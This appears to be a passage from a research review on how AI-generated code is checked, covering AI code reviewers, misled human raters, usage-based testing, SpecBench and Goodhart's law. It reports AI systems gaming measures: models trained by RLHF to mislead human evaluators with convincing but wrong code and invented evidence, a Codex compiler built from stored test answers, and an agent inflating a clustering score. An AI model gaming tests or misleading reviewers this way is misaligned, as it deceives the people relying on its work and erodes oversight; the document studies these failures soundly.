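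Overall accuracy hides how poorly a judge recognises invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Voting corrects for random mistakes, but these judges mostly shared a bias toward leniency. Jain and colleagues did better by correcting the totals for each judge's estimated error rates, which made their estimates of each model's quality accurate to within 1.2 percentage points. This correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it helps with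 comparing models but not with deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and judging feedback for students differs from reviewing software. Newer models with better tools could be stricter.

### Newer reviewers on real patches

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether three Claude 5.5 models could catch defects that tests had missed. They used 90 Django patches, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger *SWE-ABS* tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each reviewer saw the issue, the patch and the repository, and could run commands and write its own tests, but had no access to the grading tests or the internet. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

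| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
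| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model. For Opus, nearly all the gain came between low and medium, while Sonnet and Haiku kept improving up to high. But even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues obtained in new conversations do not apply to this task, because the failing patches in their study had failed the benchmark's ordinary tests, while the wrong patches here had passed them.

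Some of the reviews were shallow. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches with no recorded reasoning, and no model rejected a patch without recorded reasoning. But 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong, much as Rajasekaran's evaluator had done before tuning.

Those 111 approvals may be more defensible than they look. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. It answered yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. When Opus reviewed the patches at medium effort, it accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. If these judgements are right, the reviewer often noticed that a patch differed from the official fix and reasonably decided that the issue did not require the official behaviour. But six patches are very few, no person checked the judgements, and the model that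 made them was one of those under test.

Opus also seems to have memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced about two thirds of the changed lines that the text did not contain. Reviews that appeared to draw on such memories accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for the others. Hard patches could explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason not to assume the same error rates on private code. Shen also has a possible conflict of interest as the developer of a tool that uses AI review, though the study's conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote that tool.

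Yang and colleagues report better results on a different question. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in established software projects, and gave reviewing agents the change that had introduced each bug, without telling them that it contained one. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug. On 1,000 open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found 47.7%.

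Some of those bugs were discovered only after the project had accepted the change, so the original human reviewers had missed them. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these. This is probably the best evidence that a separate reviewer can catch what tests miss, since the bugs had already got through the project's normal checks.

A reviewer must also avoid flagging sound changes, but every change in the benchmark contained at least one known bug, so the results do not show how often the agents would raise false alarms. An agent can also list a bug among its top five comments and still approve the change, as the 111 approvals show. On 800 tasks from one company's private repositories, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can confirm only by knowing the rest of the project. Some of the remaining drop may be because the agents had memorized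 public code.

The agents mostly read and searched code. Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps, and some agents believed misleading comments or descriptions of the change. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. On this point, the newer evidence agrees with Rajasekaran's experience that a reviewer's instructions deserve a lot of attention.

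### Human reviewers can be misled too

Human judgement sets the standard for most of these automated reviewers. People also accept work that looks right, and training can make a model better at producing such work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Since human ratings are expensive, developers usually use automated ratings that imitate them.

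For the programming part of the study, the researchers first saw that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded a small model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

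The training hardly changed how often the programs were correct, but the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on their tests.

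Persuasive writing had a similar effect. In another part of the study, evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text and its argument for that answer. Training the model on a reward that imitated careful human judgements raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

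The models were small by today's standards, and the programming reward imitated hurried reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. Still, the study shows that a person's false-pass rate depends partly on how the model they are judging was trained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

The results so far are not encouraging for the idea that a person and a reviewing model together catch more than either one alone. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. The reviews did not save them time or make them more confident. Yang and colleagues also cite an industry study of 4,335 proposed changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were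 faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close on average.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, could make this worse. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one unchecked error spreads through a review process with several agents. An agent links a small change to the wrong issue, and the developer approves the link because the description looks authoritative. Later agents summarise the change in terms of that issue and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. The case shows why human approval at the end of such a process is not always an independent check.

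### The price of scepticism

Developers can tell a reviewer to be harsher, but leniency is not the only problem. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They asked whether models from older or smaller tiers could review patches by stronger agents, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Of the 154 GPT-5.4 submissions, 101 had failed the official tests, most often because the patch left something out.

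To resolve one issue, an agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent wrote a patch that checked whether the value was in the list "True, False" and added its own test. The patch looks right, but it still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

Reviewers who saw only the patch rarely caught omissions. In a small development set, Llama-3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. The researchers then supplied organised but unverified notes on the requirements, the changed code and what might be missing. With these notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the sound ones. Larger models did not reliably do better. On a separate set of 122 submissions, the largest reviewer of known size (235 billion parameters) caught 28% of the defects, while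 the smallest (8 billion) caught 70%.

When the researchers instead supplied the results of the official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer sound patches. Two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. Since the official tests define which patches count as correct, the reviewers had in effect been given the answers. The result shows that even a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence once someone has produced it.

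Guo and colleagues therefore built a process that works without the official tests. It first rejects patches that change nothing or introduce errors detectable without running the code. A language model then writes a test for the requested behaviour, and the process keeps the test only if the original code fails it. The process accepts patches that pass this test and rejects those that fail. The 8-billion-parameter model reviews the remaining patches.

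On 121 new submissions, this process caught 76% of the defective ones but wrongly rejected 21 of the 32 sound ones (66%). The final reviewer received 85 of the 121 submissions and caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. When a patch failed a generated test, the rejection was right 82% of the time, but when a patch passed, the acceptance was right only 30% of the time.

The effect of a reviewer's errors depends on how many of the incoming patches are sound. Suppose one patch in six is wrong, roughly the share that the *SWE-ABS* tests reject among Django patches that had passed the ordinary tests. Out of 1,000 patches, about 167 would be wrong and 833 sound. At the error rates Shen and colleagues measured for Opus at medium effort, a reviewer would catch 88 of the wrong patches and reject 48 sound ones. At the error rates of the process Guo and colleagues built, it would catch 127 wrong patches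 and reject about 550 sound ones, so four out of five rejections would be mistakes.

The two studies used different patches and small samples of sound ones, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off. The more lenient reviewer accepts 79 wrong patches, while the stricter one accepts at most 40 but rejects hundreds of sound patches that someone then has to find. A developer who keeps finding nothing wrong with rejected patches may well stop checking them.

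Of the 27 times that a Claude 5.5 reviewer rejected a correct patch, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had, so not every false failure is a bad review. It is unclear whether the project's maintainers would have wanted those defects fixed. In a system like Rajasekaran's, each complaint goes straight back to the generator, so nobody has to decide first whether the defect is worth fixing. A justified complaint can improve the software, but a mistaken one can make the generator change code that already works.

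## The view that software must be tested by using it

The reviewing agents that Yang and colleagues tested mostly read code and rarely ran it. People who think software should be used before it is accepted see this as a serious weakness. They argue that many faults appear only when a program runs, even though each piece of code looks correct by itself.

Some of these faults lie in the connections between parts. If a button on the first page of a web application does nothing, users cannot reach the features behind it, even though the code for those features is present and may be sound. A benchmark that grades only source code or a single screenshot can still give credit for the unreachable features, as Liu, Zou and colleagues point out in *WebCraftBench* (2026).

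Other faults lie in *state*, the information that a program carries from one action to the next. A shopping page can respond to every click and still fail to update the total when the quantity changes, or the item count when an item is deleted. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, focuses on faults like these.

A bug may appear only in very specific circumstances. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shooting game built by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The game's only known bug appears when the player pauses during the countdown between two waves of enemies. The countdown keeps running, and the pause screen never goes away.

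Appearance is also a poor guide to whether an application works. Across the 6,273 applications in *WebCraftBench*, the correlation between visual quality and usability was only 0.36 (1 would be a perfect correlation). In *WebRISE*, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 80.8 out of 100 for the look of its pages but got only 15.5% of the required responses right. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) found that scientific applications usually compiled and looked complete but often lacked coherent behaviour. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026), which tested 871 actions on 103 pages, reports a similar gap between appearance and behaviour.

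Reading the code might also reveal such faults. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 use three methods to look for bugs in 102 generated web applications.

| How Opus 4.7 looked for bugs | Share of known bugs found | Share of reports that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts that drive a browser | 42.6% | 38.3% |
| Using only mouse and keyboard | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Reading the code | 35.9% | 10.6% |

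These figures are averages over applications, and they understate how many bugs the code reader found, because an agent gets full marks on a bug-free application if it reports no bugs. The published verdicts imply that the browser-driving agent reported no bugs on 11 of the 23 bug-free applications, and that the code reader reported at least one on all 23. On the 79 applications that had bugs, the code reader seems to have found slightly more of them, about 46% against the browser-driving agent's 41%.

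But about nine in ten of the code reader's reports matched no known bug. Some may describe real bugs that nobody had recorded, though Hong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to suspected defects that never appear when the program runs. The better argument for using the software is therefore that it shows which suspected defects are real.

### Operating the interface

Suppose an agent has built a booking page for a small theatre, and a tester wants to check whether it saves bookings. The tester writes a script for Playwright, the browser-control tool that Anthropic's evaluator also used. The script starts the application with a fresh database containing one performance and ten free seats, so every run starts from the same state. It opens the page in a real browser and waits for it to load. Then it finds the name field by its visible label, types a name, selects two seats and clicks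 "Book". The test can already fail at this stage, for instance if another element covers the field or the button has no code behind it.

Next, the script checks that a confirmation appears and that the number of free seats has dropped from ten to eight. It then reloads the page, because a page can display a booking that exists only in the browser's memory. If the booking has disappeared, the application never saved it. Finally, the script checks that the database contains exactly one booking, for two seats, under the right name. Two identical bookings would mean the page had sent the request twice, which the screen might not show.

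A unit test of the function that saves bookings could pass in all these cases. It would even pass if the "Book" button never called the function.

*WebRISE* applies the same idea to 442 tasks. It describes each task as a set of states, such as "list filtered by price", and 5,495 transitions between them. To test a transition, the evaluator first returns the page to the starting state by replaying steps that have already worked. It then gives a browser agent a goal and compares the page before and after the agent acts, using screenshots and a log of changes to the page's structure. A requirement counts as met only if every check linked to it passes. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 65.6% of the transitions right. The pages have no server behind them, so the benchmark does not test lasting storage, the last step in the theatre example.

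The researchers planted 25 state-related defects in working pages to see whether checking state helps. Their method, which was designed to find such defects, caught 16 and missed 9. A simpler method, which checks the expected result of each action separately, caught 8 under a generous reading of its criterion and 1 under a strict reading. The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own method, but it is plausible that checking state catches more of these defects.

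Someone also has to decide what to try. WebGen-Bench, an earlier benchmark, has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, according to *WebGen-Agent* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the test cases from the requests, and a web-navigation agent carries them out, according to *Asuka-Bench* (2026). *WebUIProof* also has an agent run prepared test suites, on 219 tasks, including 70 3D simulations. A prepared list makes results easier to compare, but Hong and colleagues object that generated applications often have features its author did not expect, which then go untested.

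*WebCraftBench* separates exploration from grading to avoid this. An agent explores the application without seeing the grading criteria, while a coverage tool records which code has run. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that has not run and suggests what to try. On 360 applications, this guidance raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%. Applications that stayed below 70% usually had a fault that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the first page.

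These shares are high, but a function that runs once can still fail in another situation. In the paused game, a tester could run the pause and countdown functions separately without seeing the bug.

People who use an application also don't always prefer the one that works. The benchmark's scores matched human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs of applications. Among the 50 pairs whose scores clearly differed, there was only one mismatch, in which the person preferred an application that had a polished interface but crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked.

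### Combining features

A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Ten features make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Ten tests that each use a different feature alone cover all the features but none of the pairs or triples.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

Each time the number of features doubles, the number of pairs of features roughly quadruples and the number of triples grows about eight or nine times. If the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features, the tests cover a shrinking share of the ways people can use the program.

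Not every combination matters, and one test can cover several. A test that uses four features together covers six pairs, so about nine well-chosen tests can cover all 45 pairs. Engineers have spent decades studying a narrower version of this problem, how to choose combinations of input values or settings, under the name *interaction testing*. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, examined failures in systems that included medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures depended on a single value or a pair of values, fewer on three or more, and none on more than six.

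This means thorough testing takes far fewer tests than it first appears to. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but six tests are enough to try every combination of values for every pair of settings, and 13 are enough for every group of three.

The savings apply only partly to features, because the order in which people use them can matter. Applying a discount and then changing the quantity may give a different total from changing the quantity first, so ten features make 90 ordered pairs. Kuhn and colleagues also studied software written by people, most of it already in use. A coding agent that builds each feature separately to pass a separate test could leave a larger share of faults in the combinations of features.

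### The SpecBench experiment

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published *SpecBench* to measure this (another benchmark has the same name). Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that check features one at a time. The held-out tests mostly check the same features in combination.

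According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no requirements, and the specification says that people will use the features in combination. A reference program passes both sets of tests, so every task is possible. The main measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out tests has a gap of 20 percentage points. The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenCode about 2,000 times in all, at a cost of nearly $39,000.

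Visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every combination of agent and search procedure, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores. A developer who saw only the visible scores would have had almost no way to tell the better programs from the worse ones.

#### Larger programs and stronger models

The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The R² of the trend is 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and a developer could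 not predict a particular project's gap from its length.

Zhao and colleagues think the gap grows because larger programs have many more connections between their parts. The number of tests could also explain some of the gap. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. That is about one visible test for every 96 lines in a short task and one for every 840 in a long one. Someone who believes in strong automated tests would say the long tasks have too few tests.

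Stronger models had smaller gaps, although no model's gap reached zero. The researchers measured strength with MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, which is a crude guide to programming ability. Strong and weak models scored almost the same on the visible tests, so nearly all the difference in their gaps came from the held-out tests. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the models behind Codex and Claude Code in these runs. The newer models may do better, but the trend is too rough to say by how much.

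#### How a database fails when every feature works

The most common serious failure is easiest to see in a database task. SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database, and each clause of a query is a separate feature. JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Suppose a company wants to know which departments have more than two employees. Employees are in one table and department names in another, so the query needs all three:

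```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 2;
```

A sound database first matches each employee with a department, which produces a temporary table with the columns of both. It passes this table to the code for GROUP BY, which groups the rows by department name and counts them. It then passes the groups and their counts to the code for HAVING, which drops the small groups.

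Agents often wrote a separate handler for each clause instead, with no shared record of which columns exist at each stage. When a visible test groups the rows of one stored table, the GROUP BY handler can find the column in that table. In the query above, the column comes from the join, so a handler that looks only in the employees table won't find the department name, and the query fails before HAVING runs.

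One such program passed all 15 visible tests and about four of the 11 held-out ones (35%). With so few tests, the exact percentage means little. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence, because the same missing structure would break many different queries.

Each handler is correct for the queries in its own tests, so a reviewer who checked the handlers one at a time could approve them all. An experienced database engineer might well notice that they share no common structure, but *SpecBench* did not test whether one would. It therefore shows that testing features separately can miss defects, but not that reading the code would miss them too.

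#### What the gap does and does not measure

The compilers from the opening section show that a large or small gap can mean quite different things.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
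| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The compiler with the smallest gap here is a poor one, though its low visible score is not very misleading. A program that does not work at all can have a gap of zero.

Claude's C Compiler, which was written under human supervision, does not fit the argument about combinations very well. Its main fault was accepting invalid programs, and it passed more than 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs. On the same task, the unsupervised agents had a median gap of 55 points. Many programs in the GCC torture suite, which guided the supervised compiler's development, use several features, so good automated tests may have prevented faults in combining them.

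The 83.3% score may also overstate how well the software works. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from that same suite. If the software passed all 150 again, it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

The held-out tests in *SpecBench* are automated, so defenders of automated testing can accept the results and conclude that a good test suite should check features in combination. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can write enough of these tests in advance, and whether agents build better software when they can see the tests. When Zhao and colleagues made combined tests visible, the gap shrank on some tasks and grew on others.

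### Agents that search for faults

If nobody can list all the important combinations, an agent could explore the program and look for bugs. Hong and colleagues built CATTest, the collection of 102 web applications mentioned above, to test how well this works. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote each application in a single pass, with no chance to repair it. Of the 102 applications, 23 had no known bugs, and the rest had 190 in total. The requests were deliberately demanding, so typical applications may have fewer bugs.

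To compile the list of bugs, people first tried each application. Testing agents then found a substantial number of bugs that the people had missed. Annotators reproduced each reported bug by hand before adding it to the list, and repeated the process until all new reports were duplicates or mistakes.

The best agent, running Opus 4.7, scored 42.6% for finding known bugs. Opus 4.7 and seven other models had helped to compile the list of these bugs, so it probably leans towards bugs that such models can find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged almost 99% of the faulty applications to be faulty but scored only 37.7% for finding the bugs. More than three quarters of the applications were faulty, so an agent that judged every application faulty would usually have been right.

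Agents also need to know what the application should do. Each agent received a short document describing the application's features and main controls. In one run without this document, Opus 4.7's bug-finding score fell to 27.2%, from an average of 40.6% over five runs with it. Without a description, a tester can see a page respond to a click but may not know that the response is wrong.

*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where agents fail, using 508 defects from public bug reports for 61 Android applications. To report a defect, an agent must *reach* the relevant screen, *trigger* the defect by doing whatever causes it, and then *detect* that what happened is wrong. A purely visual defect needs no trigger, so reaching the screen is enough to expose it.

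A defect in a task-list application shows the three stages. An agent opens the search field, types "Exercise" and presses the search key. The application should show only matching tasks, but it still shows the full list. Opening the search field reaches the defect, and pressing the key triggers it. The agent detects the defect only if it realises that the unchanged list is the application's fault.

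| System | Reached | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained to operate screens (average of 4) | 48.9% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| General models (average of 6) | 85.4% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| Coding agents (average of 3) | 93.7% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 88.5% | 57.0% |

All the percentages are shares of the full set of defects. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 detected the most, but it missed more than a third of the defects it had exposed. Even current models often expose a defect while using the software and fail to recognise it. The tasks also directed the agents to the relevant features, so a free search would probably expose fewer defects.

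Agents sometimes mistook a real defect for their own error, such as a missed click, and sometimes blamed the application for their own misclicks. Coding agents did better partly because they could wait, look again and repeat an action before deciding.

Chen and colleagues then gave three of the agents a separate verifier, which checked the actions and screens to determine whether the application had behaved correctly. The share of defects detected rose from 40.6% to 71.0% for ByteDance's model Seed 1.8, and from 7.5% to 57.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces. The verifier runs by default on Claude Opus 4.6, so much of the second gain may come from using a stronger model. The results still support combining use with separate review, because the agents could already expose many defects that they could not recognise.

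### Cost, hidden states and delayed effects

Using software takes longer than reading its code. In CATTest, the agent that wrote browser scripts took an average of 9.1 minutes and cost about $1.80 per application. The agent limited to mouse and keyboard took 13.9 minutes and cost about $3.00, because it needed a separate model call for many small actions that one script could combine. The most expensive Claude 5.5 review of a Django patch in the previous section cost $0.12. These prices are not directly comparable, because testing a whole application is a larger job than reviewing a patch, but a developer who tests after every change will notice the difference.

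Even when agents test software by using it, they tend to try the easy actions. Hong and colleagues describe a diagram editor with four known bugs, three of which appear only during particular gestures, such as dragging a box and releasing it over a side panel. The agent mostly clicked buttons and pressed keys, so it did not perform the gestures that would have exposed those three bugs.

Some states are hard to reach by playing. In another game, *Cosmic Surge*, a powerful enemy appears after about two minutes, and a harder round begins once the player defeats it. An agent would have to survive random attacks to test either. GPT-5.5 instead downloaded the game's code and added a way to change the game's internal values. It moved the timer forward, cut the enemy's health to almost nothing and found two bugs, including a bullet that wrongly carried over into the next round.

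Changing values directly was an efficient way to test a late part of the game, but it didn't test the game as a player would use it. It can create a situation that normal play never produces, or skip steps that would have caused a different fault. Someone still has to confirm that a player could encounter the bug.

Defects with delayed effects are hard to detect for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues found that agents were worst at detecting defects in which an operation ends with the wrong result, especially when the evidence appears later or on another screen. In one case, the task was to install a game. Opus 5.5 working alone assumed the installation had succeeded. Claude Code running a DeepSeek model checked the download list but accepted an unrelated download. Claude Code running Opus 5.5 kept track of which game it had chosen and noticed the mismatch.

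A tester could see that outcome within the same session. Other features act later, such as a reminder due tomorrow or an invoice due at the end of the month, and the tester has to wait or move the clock forward to check them. Waiting makes each test slow, and moving the clock can miss faults that depend on what happens in the meantime, such as a server restart that erases the list of reminders.

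## The view that any measure degrades once it is optimised

Developers can judge a program by more tests, a separate reviewer or a session of real use, but in each case they keep the versions that score best. People who stress Goodhart's law think the problem starts with this selection. A program can score well because it is good or because of something else that raises the score, and selecting for the score favours both.

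At first, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to improve the program. A program that crashes on start-up fails every test, so fixing the crash improves both the program and its score. Once the easy improvements run out, more of the remaining ways to raise the score may have little to do with quality. A better test suite removes some of these, but a longer search can find the rest.

The same argument applies to reviewers, including human ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge search engines, predicts that systems tuned to one reviewing model will score well with that model and worse on other measures. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students accepted more wrong programs after the model had trained on a reward that imitated hurried checking.

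A measure can degrade without anyone cheating. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much it degrades depends on how much effort goes into optimising it. A test suite that worked well for a team of programmers for years might therefore become unreliable when an agent writes and scores hundreds of drafts against it overnight.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

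*Regressional* failure occurs because a score depends partly on quality and partly on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. In software, a company might run 20 agents on the same 100 tests and buy the winner. The winner is probably good, but the tests probably also happened to suit it, so it will do somewhat worse on the company's own projects.

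*Extremal* failure occurs when the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not beyond it. An agent told to make a page load faster will first remove wasted work. Once none is left, it can gain more speed only by skipping necessary work, such as checking whether stored prices are out of date. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes two versions of this failure. In one, the measure left out a factor that becomes dominant after optimisation. In the other, optimisation creates conditions in which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds.

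*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on an agent that was tuning a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent's score measured how coherent the clusters were. It found that making more and smaller clusters always raised the score, and it continued until the deep levels of the hierarchy consisted of clusters with one item each, which were perfectly coherent but useless. The developers then restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 further runs, the agent never met all three usability targets at once, which suggests that the targets conflicted.

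*Causal* failure occurs when score and quality are correlated but raising the score does not raise the quality. Projects with many tests may have fewer bugs partly because careful teams write both more tests and better code. If a manager tells an agent to double the number of tests, the agent can add hundreds that check nothing important, without improving the software.

In *adversarial* failure, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. For example, a company that sells a coding agent could train it on the tasks of a public benchmark, so that buyers see a score that is weak evidence of how well the agent does other work.

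The categories can overlap. Codex's fake compiler is an extremal failure because passing more tests usually means a better compiler, but not when the program consists of stored answers. It is also an adversarial failure if one thinks of Codex as working against the purpose of the tests. Audits have reached near-perfect scores on some benchmarks without solving the tasks, and Zhao and colleagues cite a catalogue of 331 tasks that can be exploited.

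### What a lead in score is worth

Regressional failure is the easiest to correct, because under simple assumptions there is a formula for it. Suppose that

score = quality + noise

where quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The noise averages zero, so scores and quality have the same mean, *m*. Given a program's score, the best estimate of its quality then lies on a straight line:

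expected quality = *m* + *b* × (score − *m*)

To find the slope *b*, note that a best estimate must use all the information in the score. The error that remains must therefore be uncorrelated with the score, which requires

*b* = covariance(quality, score) / var(score)

Since the noise is independent of quality, the covariance is simply var(quality), and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. So

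*b* = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variance, *b* is one half, and a program that scores 20 points above average is probably only 10 points better than average. If a better test suite cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter of the variance of quality, *b* rises to 0.8, and a program with the same score lead is probably 16 points better than average.

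This is a mild form of Goodhart's law. The score exaggerates differences in quality, but at every level a higher score still means higher expected quality. A developer who knows the two variances can correct for the exaggeration and would still choose the same program.

The effect is mild because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If large errors are common enough, and more common than large differences in the goal itself, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scores.

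Test scores could well have errors of this kind. Most compilers' visible scores might be wrong by 10 or 20 points, but a search needs to find only one program whose score is wrong by 97. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so a normal distribution fits near-perfect scores badly.

### Trying again until the tests pass

A common way to use a coding agent is to let it try repeatedly and keep the first program that passes the tests. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has a 30% chance of being sound. Sound programs always pass, and a defective one passes with probability 0.20. The chance that one attempt passes is

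0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

The agent fails ten times in a row with probability 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%, so it has a 99.7% chance of producing a passing program within ten attempts. But 14 of every 44 passing programs, or 32%, are defective. More attempts don't change that share, because the test is the same each time.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Tasks with a sound program accepted | Tasks with a defective program accepted |
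|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 64% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 68% | 32% |

Retrying here more than doubles the share of tasks that end with sound software, from 30% to 68%. But the reported success rate rises by more, so the gap between the reported and true rates grows from 14 points to 32. Keeping whatever passed was enough to widen the gap, even though no attempt was aimed at a weakness in the tests.

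Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this practice on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They had each model generate at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus test suites to check which of those were correct. As in the example, they assumed that no correct program fails the tests.

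A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, which limits how much these models can gain from retrying. If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by trying more times. Several of the models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

The researchers also found that the defective share tends to grow with the number of attempts. The table above cannot show this because it treats all tasks as equally difficult, and real tasks are not. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 55% chance of a sound program per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, and one attempt still gives 44% passes, of which 32% are defective. But the agent soon finishes the easy tasks, so most of the later passes come from the hard ones. After up to ten attempts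 per task, 46% of accepted programs are defective. Among those first accepted on the tenth attempt, 79% are defective.

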